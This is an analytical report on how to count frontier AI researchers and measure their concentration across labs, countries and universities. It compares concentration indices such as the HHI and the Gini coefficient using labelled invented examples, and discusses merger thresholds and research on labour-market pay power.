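# How to measure the concentration of frontier AI research talent, and what the measure can tell you

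## What talent concentration means and why people want to measure it

Talent concentration in artificial intelligence is the degree to which a few employers, countries or individuals account for most of the skilled work behind the strongest AI models. The frontier is the best capability available at a given moment, and a frontier lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose models at or near it. Staff at these labs usually start by gathering and filtering enormous quantities of text, code and images. They test design ideas in small experiments, then run a large training job that can use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Afterwards they train the model further so that it follows instructions and uses tools, test it for dangerous abilities, and release it to customers.

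No agreed line separates frontier labs from other AI companies. *AI companies*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, has no formal criteria for inclusion. Its compilers favour companies with models near the frontier or with large commercial weight, and they have so far left out the Chinese company Alibaba because they have too little data on it. The OECD judges by model quality and price, and by that test the number of developers reaching the frontier rose from two to eight in three years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* uses computing power instead and puts five labs at the frontier in late 2025. Any claim that three labs employ most of the field's best people therefore depends on how many labs are counted as part of the field.

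The main employers in late 2026 are easier to list than to rank. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 4,500 staff in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Tetley (2026). Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). On 26 October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opens a sale of shares to the public. Its staff cost $1.7 billion in one quarter, or $107,000 per worker per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*), which implies roughly 5,300 people. Google DeepMind had many more staff than either company in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*, though several of its best-known researchers left in 2026. Meta and Microsoft each have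 a group with "superintelligence" in its name, and SpaceXAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. The Chinese developers include ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Z.ai makes the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on a cybersecurity index in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Other employers include Mistral AI in France and start-ups founded by former lab researchers, such as Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI and Ineffable Intelligence.

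A frontier researcher, here, is a person whose research or engineering work directly improves frontier models. This excludes the many people on these payrolls who sell models, keep the accounts or answer customers. Sources define the group very differently. Zeki Data, a British data company whose analysis appears in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, counted 20,900 people at ten companies. It included research scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff", but left out managers and executives. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used a much broader definition. It identified workers by the AI skills in their employment records and traced 109,045 job moves into American public companies between 2010 and 2023. That definition will also include a bank's fraud-detection team. Neither definition is wrong, but the two counts are barely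 comparable, so anyone who reports a count has to state the definition behind it.

### People as an input

The usual account of what goes into an AI model did not at first list people. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, reduced modern AI to computing power, algorithms and data. The paper still implies a role for people, since its example, the language model GPT-3, starts with engineers who assembled almost a trillion words, filtered them and devised the algorithm. By 2023, when Micah Musser and colleagues surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for CSET, "talented researchers" came first in the list of things that progress depends on. ARI's *The Weakest Link*, on competition between the United States and China, names compute, energy, data and talent, and argues that a system is only as strong as the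 weakest of them.

The inputs to AI progress can be grouped into computing power, algorithms and data, and people. Algorithms and data belong together because both are products of research that a rival can copy once it has them. People produce new algorithms and datasets, and they cost less than computing. Epoch AI estimates that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic a little under $10 billion between July and September 2026, which is almost six times the quarterly staff bill that Kabir reported. Fried (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that the company has committed to $637 billion of computing in all. The ratio of computing to staff spending doesn't show how much each input contributes to progress, which is harder to measure.

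People are the hardest of the three to count. Outsiders can track chips through shipments and power connections, though even those estimates are loose. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit), because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between the lab and its other businesses. Frontier researchers, unlike surgeons or airline pilots, don't need a licence, and no register lists them, so anyone counting them has to use records made for other purposes. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) estimated the machine-learning research staff of consulting firms from LinkedIn résumés. *AI Spillover is Different* had to discard 135,550 employee records, about 9.5% of its original sample, partly because "ai" also appears in the French "j'ai" and "CV" often means curriculum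 vitae rather than computer vision. Job adverts can't replace such records because, as Epoch AI points out, they show the roles a company wants to fill, not the staff it has.

Much of the skill is also tacit, which means people can use it but cannot fully write it down. An experienced engineer may sense from a few odd readings that a training run is about to fail, but that ability does not show up in a job title or a list of papers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law can hold back specific information but do not stop tacit expertise from spreading when researchers change jobs.

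Researchers can also move to a rival within weeks, whereas a data centre takes a long time to build. Nolan reported that Google lost two celebrated researchers to different competitors within a day of each other in June 2026. Growth alone can also make a headcount out of date. If OpenAI hired as planned, a headcount that was correct in March would be more than 40% too low by December.

### Four kinds of concentration

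The phrase "concentration of talent" covers four different things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

Concentration among companies describes how frontier researchers are divided among employers. It can stay the same while the companies at the top change, so *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), a study of job moves between listed firms, warns against monitoring concentration alone.

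Concentration among countries describes where researchers work. The United States has more AI talent than any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), yet the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The stock of researchers and the flow of new arrivals can therefore give opposite impressions of the same country. For most of the world, the problem is having too few researchers. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a clustering effect in which large companies in rich countries offer salaries and resources that employers elsewhere cannot match.

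Another concern is the balance between industry and universities. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) warns that a few companies draw away the people who would have trained the next generation of researchers.

Concentration among individuals concerns output rather than jobs. A few people may produce most of the advances, wherever they work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed this idea in November 2024 as "Talent density beats talent mass". Contrary Research, which records the quote, also reports that the company had deliberately slowed its hiring to keep quality up. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) mapped the people and organisations behind large language models and found that the people across frontier labs formed a small, dense network.

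These four can move in different directions at once. In an invented industry of 1,000 frontier researchers, lab A employs 480 in country X in year one, and lab B employs 320 in country Y. Universities employ the other 200, with 120 in X and 80 in Y. Over the next four years, two groups leave A to found labs C and D, also in X. The three labs in X together hire 130 people from B and 150 from universities in both countries. By year five, A has 285 researchers, C has 240, D has 235 and B has 190. Only 50 remain in universities, 40 of them in X. In each period, ten people lead half of the most important advances.

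| Kind of concentration | Measure (all figures invented) | Year one | Year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among companies | Largest lab's share of company researchers | 60% | 30% |
| Among countries | Country X's share of all researchers | 60% | 80% |
| Industry and universities | Companies' share of all researchers | 80% | 95% |
| Among individuals | Share of main advances led by ten people | 50% | 50% |

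A competition authority in X would see a market opening up. The science ministry in Y would see its researchers leaving. Both would be right. The OECD's figures have something of the same shape: while the number of developers at the frontier went from two to eight, the overwhelming majority of leading models still came from the United States or China. (That is a count of developers, though, and a new developer with 50 researchers weighs as much in it as an old one with 5,000.)

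### What people expect concentration to do

People want to measure talent concentration mostly because they think it has effects. Andy Konwinski, whose Laude Institute promotes open AI research, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) he objects to a response in which a handful of private companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier. Heath (2026), in *The AI frontier is closing*, reported that researchers at a meeting the institute convened in San Francisco returned all day to the pooling of talent, compute and data in a few closed labs. Funders of safety research have a more practical interest. *How much technical talent is there?* calls access to technical talent the bottleneck for their field, and looks for that talent in consulting firms because few organisations outside the frontier labs and some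 academic groups can do difficult alignment work quickly.

Behind these concerns lie three claims that evidence can test.

One claim is that concentration predicts which lab leads in capability. In its strong form, the claim is that the lab with the largest share of the best frontier researchers will later have the best models, because only a small group has the experience to train such models and that group's work sets the lab's pace. Nolan's reporting takes roughly this view, and so do some investors. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* describes newer labs, including DeepSeek, that claim talent rather than computing scale as their advantage. There are several reasons to doubt the claim. Researchers still argue about how much people matter relative to hardware, and a rich lab can buy plenty of both, which makes their effects hard to separate. Causation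 may also run the other way, since *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* describes leading companies attracting more talent because they lead. According to the OECD, a developer typically stays at the frontier for only a few months, so a staff share that shifts over a year or two cannot by itself explain such rapid changes in the lead. And if density is what matters, as Amodei's slogan has it, headcount is the wrong variable to measure.

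Another claim is that researchers who have learned to test models for dangerous capabilities, or to hold back a release until the tests are done, bring these habits to their next employer, so a small and mobile workforce spreads good practice through the whole industry. *Pathways to AGI* gives this claim its best support. It traces the lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which drew most heavily on Google Brain, and says that individuals bring their ethical practice as well as their technical knowledge to the organisations they join. Anthropic's founding is the obvious example, but it may be misleading, because founders can write the rules, while an ordinary recruit joins a lab that already has managers, deadlines and a safety framework (published rules on which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it does when it finds them).

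Interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggest that such habits come from the employer. Every participant from a frontier company reported regular internal discussion of AI systems that improve AI research, and they said their companies encouraged it. Academic participants had often given the subject little thought. If employers do shape researchers' views, people who move to a new employer may change theirs. But people who already worry about the subject may choose companies where colleagues discuss it, so the interviews cannot show that the employer is the cause.

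The last claim is that concentration changes which governance levers work, meaning anything a government, board or workforce can use to change what a lab does. If a few companies employ nearly everyone who can build a frontier model, a regulator can reach nearly all of the work through those companies, and secrets are easier to guard because they are held at fewer sites. But employees can leave and take their knowledge with them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* gives reason to think that contracts will not prevent this, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists the protection of unpublished algorithmic secrets as an open problem. Its questions include how the Manhattan Project handled information security and what stops former spies from defecting.

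Concentration can both strengthen and weaken researchers' leverage over their employers. Scarce researchers are hard to replace, so their threats to resign carry some force. But when there are fewer labs, they have fewer places to go, and a researcher who objects to what one lab is doing may find the next lab doing the same thing. Formal voting power has so far been a poor substitute for this leverage. Anthropic's filing creates a class of employee shares that can vote only on certain limited matters, while a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to stockholders.

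## Deciding whom to count and finding staff numbers

Testing any of these claims requires a count of frontier researchers at each lab, which labs seldom publish. An outsider making the count has to decide which jobs qualify, which employers to include, what date to use, and whether to count all of a company like Google or only its AI division. The available figures rarely fit those decisions exactly, so it helps to know whether each mismatch raises or lowers the result.

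### Which jobs

The narrowest rule is to count only research scientists. At a frontier lab, that leaves out the engineers who keep a training run going across thousands of chips, although their work can improve the model as directly as a new design idea. Job titles don't separate the two groups. According to the website BestHub, 80% of Anthropic's engineers share the title "Member of Technical Staff", whatever their seniority. A search for "research scientist" would miss most of them, and a search for the shared title would presumably also include engineers who build the app or the billing system. Requiring a doctorate works no better. BestHub puts the share of engineering staff who hold one at 13.7%, so this rule would cut the count to about a seventh.

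Official statistics are too coarse to help. The nearest match in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* finds the tasks listed there much too broad for tracking AI research. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* comes closer by applying its own definition of AI development jobs to job adverts and worker profiles from Lightcast, a labour-market data company. The profiles include each person's past employers, education and skills. This method suits CSET's purpose, which was to survey the national workforce, but most of the people it finds will never have worked on a frontier model.

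Even insiders do not always separate researchers from engineers. In October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of their own company. One of its charts puts engineering and research in a single group, according to Hochstein (2026) in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

The safest course is to report both a narrow count and a broad one. If the same lab comes first in both, the choice of whom to count matters less. Zeki's count, which included members of technical staff but not managers, is fairly broad.

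Rules about seniority can distort a trend as well as a total. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an account of the Anthropic study by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, gives the junior share of the company's technical staff as 21% in early 2025 and 14% in 2026. A count that left out juniors would therefore have covered 79% of technical staff in early 2025 and 86% in 2026, and would overstate the ratio of the later workforce to the earlier one by about 9%.

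A headcount also omits AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for staff. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six hours for every hour a person worked. Two labs with the same number of researchers may therefore do very different amounts of research.

### Which employers

Leaving out an employer raises every other employer's share. In a hypothetical example, three labs have 500, 300 and 200 researchers, so the largest has 50% of the total. Counting a fourth lab with 250 researchers lowers that share to 40%.

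Epoch AI's database has no formal criteria for inclusion, so its list of companies depends heavily on judgement. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) explains that the list began with developers for which training their own models is a core priority. It classes Anysphere and Perplexity as application developers, Scale AI and Mercor as data vendors, and Microsoft and Amazon as cloud companies. Microsoft is hard to classify because it now has its own superintelligence group.

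Epoch AI has expanded the database from seven companies in September 2025 to eleven, so some of the growth in total staff between two dates will come only from the longer list. It is better to fix the list of employers first and apply it to every year, adding each new lab from its founding date.

### Which date

OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough in size that a three-month gap between their staff counts can reverse their order. Tetley's figure for OpenAI is about 4,500 in March 2026. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* uses public professional data to estimate that Anthropic had 4,000 employees in the first quarter and 4,747 in June. If the first-quarter estimate is for March, OpenAI was larger that month, with 53% of the combined staff. Comparing Anthropic's June figure with OpenAI's March figure puts Anthropic slightly ahead. But OpenAI was also hiring, and at the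 steady pace it needed to reach 8,000 by December, it would have had nearly 5,700 people by the end of June. Anthropic's share would then have been about 46%.

Company accounts raise a different problem with dates. They are about as trustworthy a source as an outsider can get, but the staff number in them may be an average over the year. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, took one such average, 110 staff, from the UK company's accounts. A subsidiary that grew steadily from 60 people in January to 160 in December (invented figures) would also report 110, and a reader who took this for the year-end total would undercount by 50.

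### A whole company or its AI division

Google employs far more people in search, advertising and other businesses than in frontier research, so counting all of them would make its total far larger than any other lab's. When a company has a main AI division that covers most of its AI work, Epoch AI counts only that division's staff. For Google, that division is Google DeepMind, which absorbed another Google lab, Google Brain.

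This is sensible, but it does not make DeepMind comparable with OpenAI. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's total includes many people in support roles whose counterparts at Google may work outside the AI division. Sales staff are the clearest example. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, learned little about sales from DeepMind's job adverts because Google's existing sales organisation handles the Gemini models. Counting only the AI division can also leave out people elsewhere in Google who work on AI research or AI products.

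A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of staff to count can affect an employer's share. A conglomerate has 100,000 staff, including 5,000 in its AI division, and an independent lab has 5,000. The conglomerate has 95% of the combined staff if everyone is counted, but 50% if only its AI division is. Excluding sales, support and administration removes 500 people from the division and 2,500 from the lab, which raises the division's share to 64%. Of the three figures, this is the closest to what a study of research talent is meant to measure.

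Outsourcing creates similar differences between independent companies. In March 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, was advertising 27 jobs in human data, which includes labelling examples for models to learn from. Denain and Hutcheson found no dedicated labelling roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, and say that other labs tend to outsource this work or keep the hiring less visible. If OpenAI uses a contractor for labelling, its headcount leaves out those workers, whereas xAI's includes the labellers it employs.

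Whether to count a whole company or only one division matters less for some Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* reports that start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot advertise mainly for work on language models and products built on them, while the large platform companies do a wider range of research. DeepSeek's total staff is therefore a better proxy for the number of people building its models than a platform company's total would be.

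### Where the staff counts come from

Epoch AI collects its staff counts from official statements, from executives and employees, and from press reports, which often rely on insiders or leaked documents. Each record has a type: the full company, the full AI division, one division or role, or contractors. A user who wants comparable figures should first filter by type. Epoch tries to count full-time, permanent staff but warns that not all companies measure this the same way.

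Each record also has a confidence rating. You et al. mark a figure "Confident" when it is specific and comes from a primary or official source, "Likely" when it comes from a credible secondary source such as a news report, and "Uncertain" when the source is weaker or the claim itself is doubtful. The rating applies to the number as reported, so an official total for a whole company can be rated "Confident" and still be a poor estimate of how many researchers work there.

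The notes are worth reading because they can show when two sources are not independent. OpenAI's earliest record gives 52 people for 2016, from the tax return of the company's non-profit. The *New York Times* printed the same number, but the compilers think the newspaper probably took it from the same return, in which case the article doesn't independently confirm the figure.

New staff figures come out slowly. Between September 2025 and late 2026, the number of revenue reports in the database rose from 30 to 74, while the number of staff counts rose only from 40 to 51. To calculate revenue per employee, Epoch AI therefore updates old headcounts by assuming that staff numbers kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. It adds that even a newly reported headcount may be months old.

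The same method works on Revelio Labs' headcount series for Anthropic, which rose from 3,134 at the end of 2025 to 4,747 in June. Extending the series to the end of November gives about 6,100 people if the company keeps adding the same number each month and about 6,700 if it keeps growing by the same percentage. The two estimates differ by about 600 people after only five months.

| Employer | Staff | Date | Basis |
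|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 4,500 | March 2026 | Press report, whole company |
| OpenAI's UK arm | 110 | Average for 2025 | Company accounts, from Ingham |
| Anthropic | 4,747 | June 2026 | Estimate by Revelio Labs, whole company |

Anthropic's total is less certain than its four digits suggest. The staff costs Kabir reported imply roughly 5,300 people, which fits Revelio Labs' series reasonably well. But Anthropic reported in its own study that it tripled in size over the past year. Three times Revelio Labs' figure for September 2025 is about 7,400, well above what the series would give for September 2026. Revelio Labs may be missing people, or Anthropic may have rounded up generously or used a different twelve-month period.

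Recent figures are harder to find for labs inside larger companies, because Google and Meta report staff only for the whole company. Epoch AI's 2025 figures, which put Google DeepMind first, have the problems of comparing a division with a whole company.

None of these totals counts researchers separately. Revelio Labs divides Anthropic's staff into sales and marketing (36.3%), finance and operations (34.5%) and engineering (29.1%), but it has no category for research. Its regional figures also look odd, with 133 employees in sub-Saharan Africa at a median salary of $14,000 a year, while the company's average worker costs $107,000 a month. Some of those people may be contractors or may have no real connection with Anthropic. I would not treat the 29.1% in engineering as the share of staff who do research.

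### What job adverts add

Job adverts are public, and they separate research from sales. Denain and Hutcheson sorted the open roles at the leading labs in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, making it the largest category at both companies. Part of the rise came from roles for technical staff who help customers use AI. They may have "engineer" in their titles, but they do not improve the models.

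If hiring follows the adverts, headcount will grow much faster than research staff. For example, a hypothetical lab has 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers. If it doubles in size and 12% of the recruits are researchers, it will have 520 researchers among 2,000 staff. Its research staff will have grown by only 30%, and the share of researchers will have fallen from 40% to 26%. Total headcount would therefore overstate the growth in research staff more than threefold.

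The 12% and 7% figures probably underestimate hiring for frontier research in the broad sense. Some engineers build the practice environments in which models learn new skills, or the systems that training runs on, and adverts for these jobs may be classified as engineering. The figures are also a poor guide to existing staff, since a lab with a large, settled research group and a new sales team will advertise mostly for salespeople.

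Job adverts also don't show how many people a lab hired. As Denain and Hutcheson note, one listing for a research engineer may produce one recruit, ten or none. Revelio Labs counted 2,532 new Anthropic adverts in the first half of 2026, while its estimate of the company's staff rose by 1,613. Each advert therefore did not simply add one member of staff, but the gap does not give a success rate, because some recruits replaced people who had left and some adverts filled several posts. Some adverts also stay up for years. In August 2026 FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a small tracker of job boards, listed an OpenAI advert for a safety-training researcher that had been open for 3.2 years and one for an alignment researcher that had been open for two years. A lab may use such a listing to recruit continuously, or it may never have found the right person. When a listing disappears, FirstIn records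 it as "filled or pulled", because an outsider cannot tell which.

Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of job adverts from Anthropic and OpenAI, last updated on 25 November 2026. Unlike a single snapshot, a daily record can show when a listing first appeared and how long it stayed up, so analysts can separate new demand from old listings. However, the archive covers only two employers and cannot show who got the job. The large share of sales roles also appears in adverts from after March. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous analysis of adverts from May 2026, put sales and related work at 29% of OpenAI's open roles, almost the same as Denain and Hutcheson's figure for March.

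A last invented example puts these choices together. Labs P and Q each employ 4,000 people.

| Staff (all figures invented) | Lab P | Lab Q |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientists | 300 | 200 |
| Engineers who train, test and improve models | 900 | 200 |
| Product engineers | 900 | 800 |
| Sales and customer support | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Finance, legal, recruitment and other | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 4,000 | 4,000 |

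P has 50% of the pair's staff, 60% of the research scientists, and 64% of all scientists and engineers. Frontier researchers are the people in the first two rows, 1,200 at P and 400 at Q, so P has 75% of them.

Job adverts could give the opposite ranking. Suppose each lab has 400 open roles, with 28 for research at P and 48 at Q. Ranking the labs by research adverts would put Q first, but Q may be advertising more only because it has so few researchers.

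## Calculating a concentration index

A concentration index turns the counts of researchers at each employer into a single number. Five such indices are in common use, and one can show concentration rising in a field while another shows it falling. This section compares them using an invented field in which five labs employ 4,000, 3,000, 2,000, 600 and 400 frontier researchers. The labs' shares of the 10,000 total are 40%, 30%, 20%, 6% and 4%.

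### The five measures

The concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest few employers. For the top three, with s₁ as the largest share, s₂ as the next and so on:

CR₃ = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9

The top three labs employ 90% of the researchers. This combined share is easy to explain, and calculating it requires figures only for the biggest labs and the total. But it doesn't show how researchers are divided among the top three. Shares of 30, 30, 30, 5 and 5% give 90%, and so do shares of 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5%, although only the second field has a dominant employer.

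The Herfindahl index (HHI) can tell those two fields apart because it squares each share before adding them up:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.0036 + 0.0016 = 0.295

The field with three equal leaders has an HHI of 0.275, and the one with a dominant employer has an HHI of 0.65. Squaring the shares makes the index depend mostly on the largest employers. In the five-lab case, the biggest lab has ten times as many researchers as the smallest but adds a hundred times as much to the index. The index is also the probability that two researchers picked at random work for the same lab, if the same person can be picked twice. In the five-lab case, that probability is 29.5%.

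According to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the HHI rises when there are fewer employers and when their sizes become more unequal. Five equal labs would have an HHI of 0.2, so inequality accounts for the other 0.095 here. The index alone doesn't show this split, because a field with one lab employing 54% of the researchers and many tiny rivals would have almost the same HHI as these five unequal labs.

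Small employers hardly affect the HHI, which is useful for an outsider with patchy data. Someone who knew only the top three shares could still place the index between 0.29, if the remaining 10% of researchers were scattered among many employers, and 0.30, if they all worked for one. An error in the largest lab's headcount changes the index more. If that lab actually had 5,000 researchers, the HHI would be 0.318.

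The effective number of employers is one divided by the HHI:

N = 1 / HHI = 1 / 0.295 = 3.4

An index of 0.295 means the field is as concentrated as one with 3.4 labs of equal size. The two figures are equivalent, but most readers will find 3.4 labs easier to picture.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the employers on the list. To calculate it, sort the employers from smallest (x₁) to largest (xₙ), multiply each headcount by its position, and add up the results. With X as the total number of researchers:

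G = 2 × (1x₁ + 2x₂ + … + nxₙ) / (nX) − (n + 1) / n

For the five labs, the sum in brackets is 39,600, which gives a Gini of 0.38. The Gini doesn't measure how few employers there are. It is 0 both for two labs with 5,000 researchers each and for 100 labs with 100 each, although the HHI is 0.5 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Its maximum also depends on the number of employers listed, and is 0.8 for five.

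The top-decile share is the proportion of the total held by the largest tenth of employers. A tenth of five labs is half a lab, so the measure is useless here and suits only long lists. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, applied it to a network of business ties between AI companies, such as partnerships, investments and supply deals. The top tenth held 80% of the ties, but the network contains 3,677 companies, so that tenth is nearly 370 companies rather than a handful.

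### When the list gets longer

Suppose the analyst discovers five more employers, all start-ups with ten researchers each. They add only 0.5% to the number of people, so the HHI falls only slightly, from 0.295 to 0.292. But the Gini rises from 0.38 to 0.69, because half the employers on the list now have almost no researchers.

If the sample instead consists of the original five labs plus 10,000 university researchers, spread over 500 universities with 20 each, the HHI falls to about 0.074, a quarter of its original value, even though nobody at the labs has moved.

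| Employers counted (all figures invented) | Top three's share | HHI | Effective number | Gini | Top-decile share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five labs | 90% | 0.295 | 3.4 | 0.38 | Not meaningful |
| Five labs and five start-ups | 90% | 0.292 | 3.4 | 0.69 | 40% |
| Five labs and 500 universities | 45% | 0.074 | 13.5 | 0.49 | 55% |

Including the universities raises the Gini but sharply lowers the HHI. Both results are arithmetically correct. The Gini rises because of the large gap between five big employers and 500 small ones, and the HHI falls because half the researchers now work at very small employers.

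The HHI also depends on how the analyst groups the new people. If all 10,000 were in a single row called "academia", the HHI would be 0.324, higher than for the five labs alone. The index also counts a row called "other" or "unknown" as a single employer unless the analyst removes it.

Real data show the same disagreement between indices. For the whole network of AI companies, Cen and colleagues calculated a Gini of 0.835 and an HHI of 0.020. Among ties that involve AI data, the Gini was lower, at 0.764, but the HHI was higher, at 0.026. So the data business is less concentrated than the whole industry by one measure and more concentrated by the other. (These figures count ties without regard to their size. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would raise the measured concentration.)

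Their account of the trend is harder to accept as it stands. They conclude that concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026, because the Gini, the top-decile share and 1/HHI all trended upwards. But a rise in 1/HHI means that the effective number of companies grew, so concentration fell by that measure. Unless the text is mistaken about 1/HHI, the measures moved in opposite directions. That could easily happen in a network that was gaining companies throughout the period, since a growing number of small companies can push up the Gini while the HHI falls.

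Analysts can make the Gini steadier by leaving out the smallest employers, but the result then depends on the cut-off. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* reports a Gini of 0.785 for AI hiring in 2022, counting only firms that received at least one worker that year.

In the hypothetical example, adding the universities changed the HHI far more than any plausible error in the labs' headcounts would. The choice of denominator, meaning the full set of people and employers under study, can therefore matter more than the choice of index, and it should depend on the question. A study of how many organisations could train a frontier model should exclude universities, because they lack the computing power, but a study of who will teach the next generation of researchers has to include them.

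### The merger thresholds

American competition agencies publish the best-known thresholds for whether an HHI is high, which they use to judge mergers. The agencies write shares as percentages rather than fractions, so their scale runs to 10,000 and the five labs' HHI of 0.295 becomes 2,952. According to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Five equal firms would score 2,000 and six would score 1,667, so the threshold falls between five and six equal competitors.

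The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. A high score alone does not trigger this presumption, and the companies can try to rebut it. A merger between firms with shares of a% and b% raises the index by 2ab. If the two smallest labs merged, the index would rise by 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 points, too few to trigger the presumption. If the largest lab bought the fourth-largest, the index would rise by 480 points.

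If the market includes universities, every lab's share halves. If the largest lab then bought the fourth-largest, the index would rise by 120 points to about 863, and the merged lab would have 23% of the researchers. Neither presumption would apply. If the two largest labs merged, one would still apply, because together they would have 35% of the researchers.

The threshold has also changed. The agencies set it at 1,800 in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. The 2010 guidelines also required a rise of more than 200 points (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Many labour market studies from 2010 to 2023 use 2,500, so "highly concentrated" in those papers describes a more concentrated market than it does today. The Federal Trade Commission announced in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect.

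These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to researchers, because the agencies wrote them for mergers and for shares of a product market. A lab can gain researchers without a merger. If 300 of the fourth lab's 600 researchers took jobs at the largest lab one at a time, the HHI would rise by 222 points.

People are also harder to substitute than most products. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 10*, which covers employers and other buyers, explains that changing jobs is slow and costly and that worker and employer must each want the other, which often leaves only a few employers competing for any one person. It says concern may therefore begin at a lower level of concentration than in product markets, but gives no number. ICLE doubts even that general claim, arguing in a white paper that the guidelines do not fully address the limits of the economic models and evidence behind it.

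Counting the significant competitors may suit frontier labs better than the HHI. *Guideline 1* allows the agencies to use this count instead, and says it is most useful when there is a gap between those competitors and their smaller rivals, or when shares are hard to measure, as they are for frontier researchers. In the five-lab case, shares drop from 20% for the third lab to 6% for the fourth, so the count would be three.

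### Labour markets and the power to set pay

Labour economists study concentration because it may give employers monopsony power, the ability to hold wages below what workers would earn if more employers were bidding for them. They usually define a labour market as one occupation in one local area and calculate the HHI from each employer's share of the job adverts.

*Concentration in US labor markets* (Azar, Marinescu and colleagues, 2020) calculated HHIs for local labor markets using nearly all American online vacancies in 2016. The average was 4,378, equivalent to 2.3 equal-sized employers. The five invented labs are less concentrated than that, but the average gives a market of 20 workers the same weight as one of 20,000. Markets above 2,500 made up 60% of all markets but only 16% of employment. Wages tended to be lower in more concentrated markets. Measured concentration had no relationship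 with an occupation's skill level, so we can't assume that the market for a highly skilled occupation is competitive.

In the model in *Granular Search, Market Structure, and Wages*, concentration lowers pay because a large employer's workers have fewer jobs elsewhere to turn to, which weakens their bargaining position. Suppose that a researcher who quits one of the five labs finds the next vacancy at random, with each lab's chance of supplying it equal to its share of researchers. The chance of returning to the same lab is 40% for someone from the largest lab and 4% for someone from the smallest. The average across all 10,000 researchers is 29.5%, which is equal to the HHI. In this model, employers' power lowers pay but has little effect on how many people they hire, so rapid hiring would not prove that a lab lacks this power.

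All this assumes that the researcher stays in the same occupation. An HHI treats every job inside the market as equally good for the worker and every job outside it as irrelevant. In *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2024) tested how much that assumption matters, using 16 million American résumés to see where people went when they changed jobs. In the median occupation, 24% of those who changed jobs also left the occupation.

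In their model, the value of a worker's alternatives within the occupation depends on π × (1 − HHI), where π is the chance that the worker's next job is in the same occupation. To use invented values, a 0.1 rise in the HHI would lower this term by 0.09 for a specialist with a π of 0.9, but by only 0.05 for a generalist with a π of 0.5. Concentration should therefore hurt workers more when they can't easily switch occupations.

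To test this, Schubert and colleagues needed changes in concentration that did not come from local conditions, since a struggling town may have both few employers and low wages. They used large companies' national hiring drives, which raise concentration where the company already dominates the local market and can lower it where the company is small. Moving from the median level of concentration to the 95th percentile cut pay by about 10% in the least mobile quarter of occupations, which includes nurses and security guards, and by about 3% in the most mobile quarter, which includes bank tellers.

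Schubert and colleagues also built a broader kind of market that includes the other occupations a worker is likely to move to. It treats moves in each direction separately, because specialists can often take general jobs but generalists cannot take specialist ones. Frontier researchers probably fit that pattern, since they could work at a bank or an ordinary software company, but few people there could replace them. Only a handful of employers have the computing power a researcher would need to keep doing the same work.

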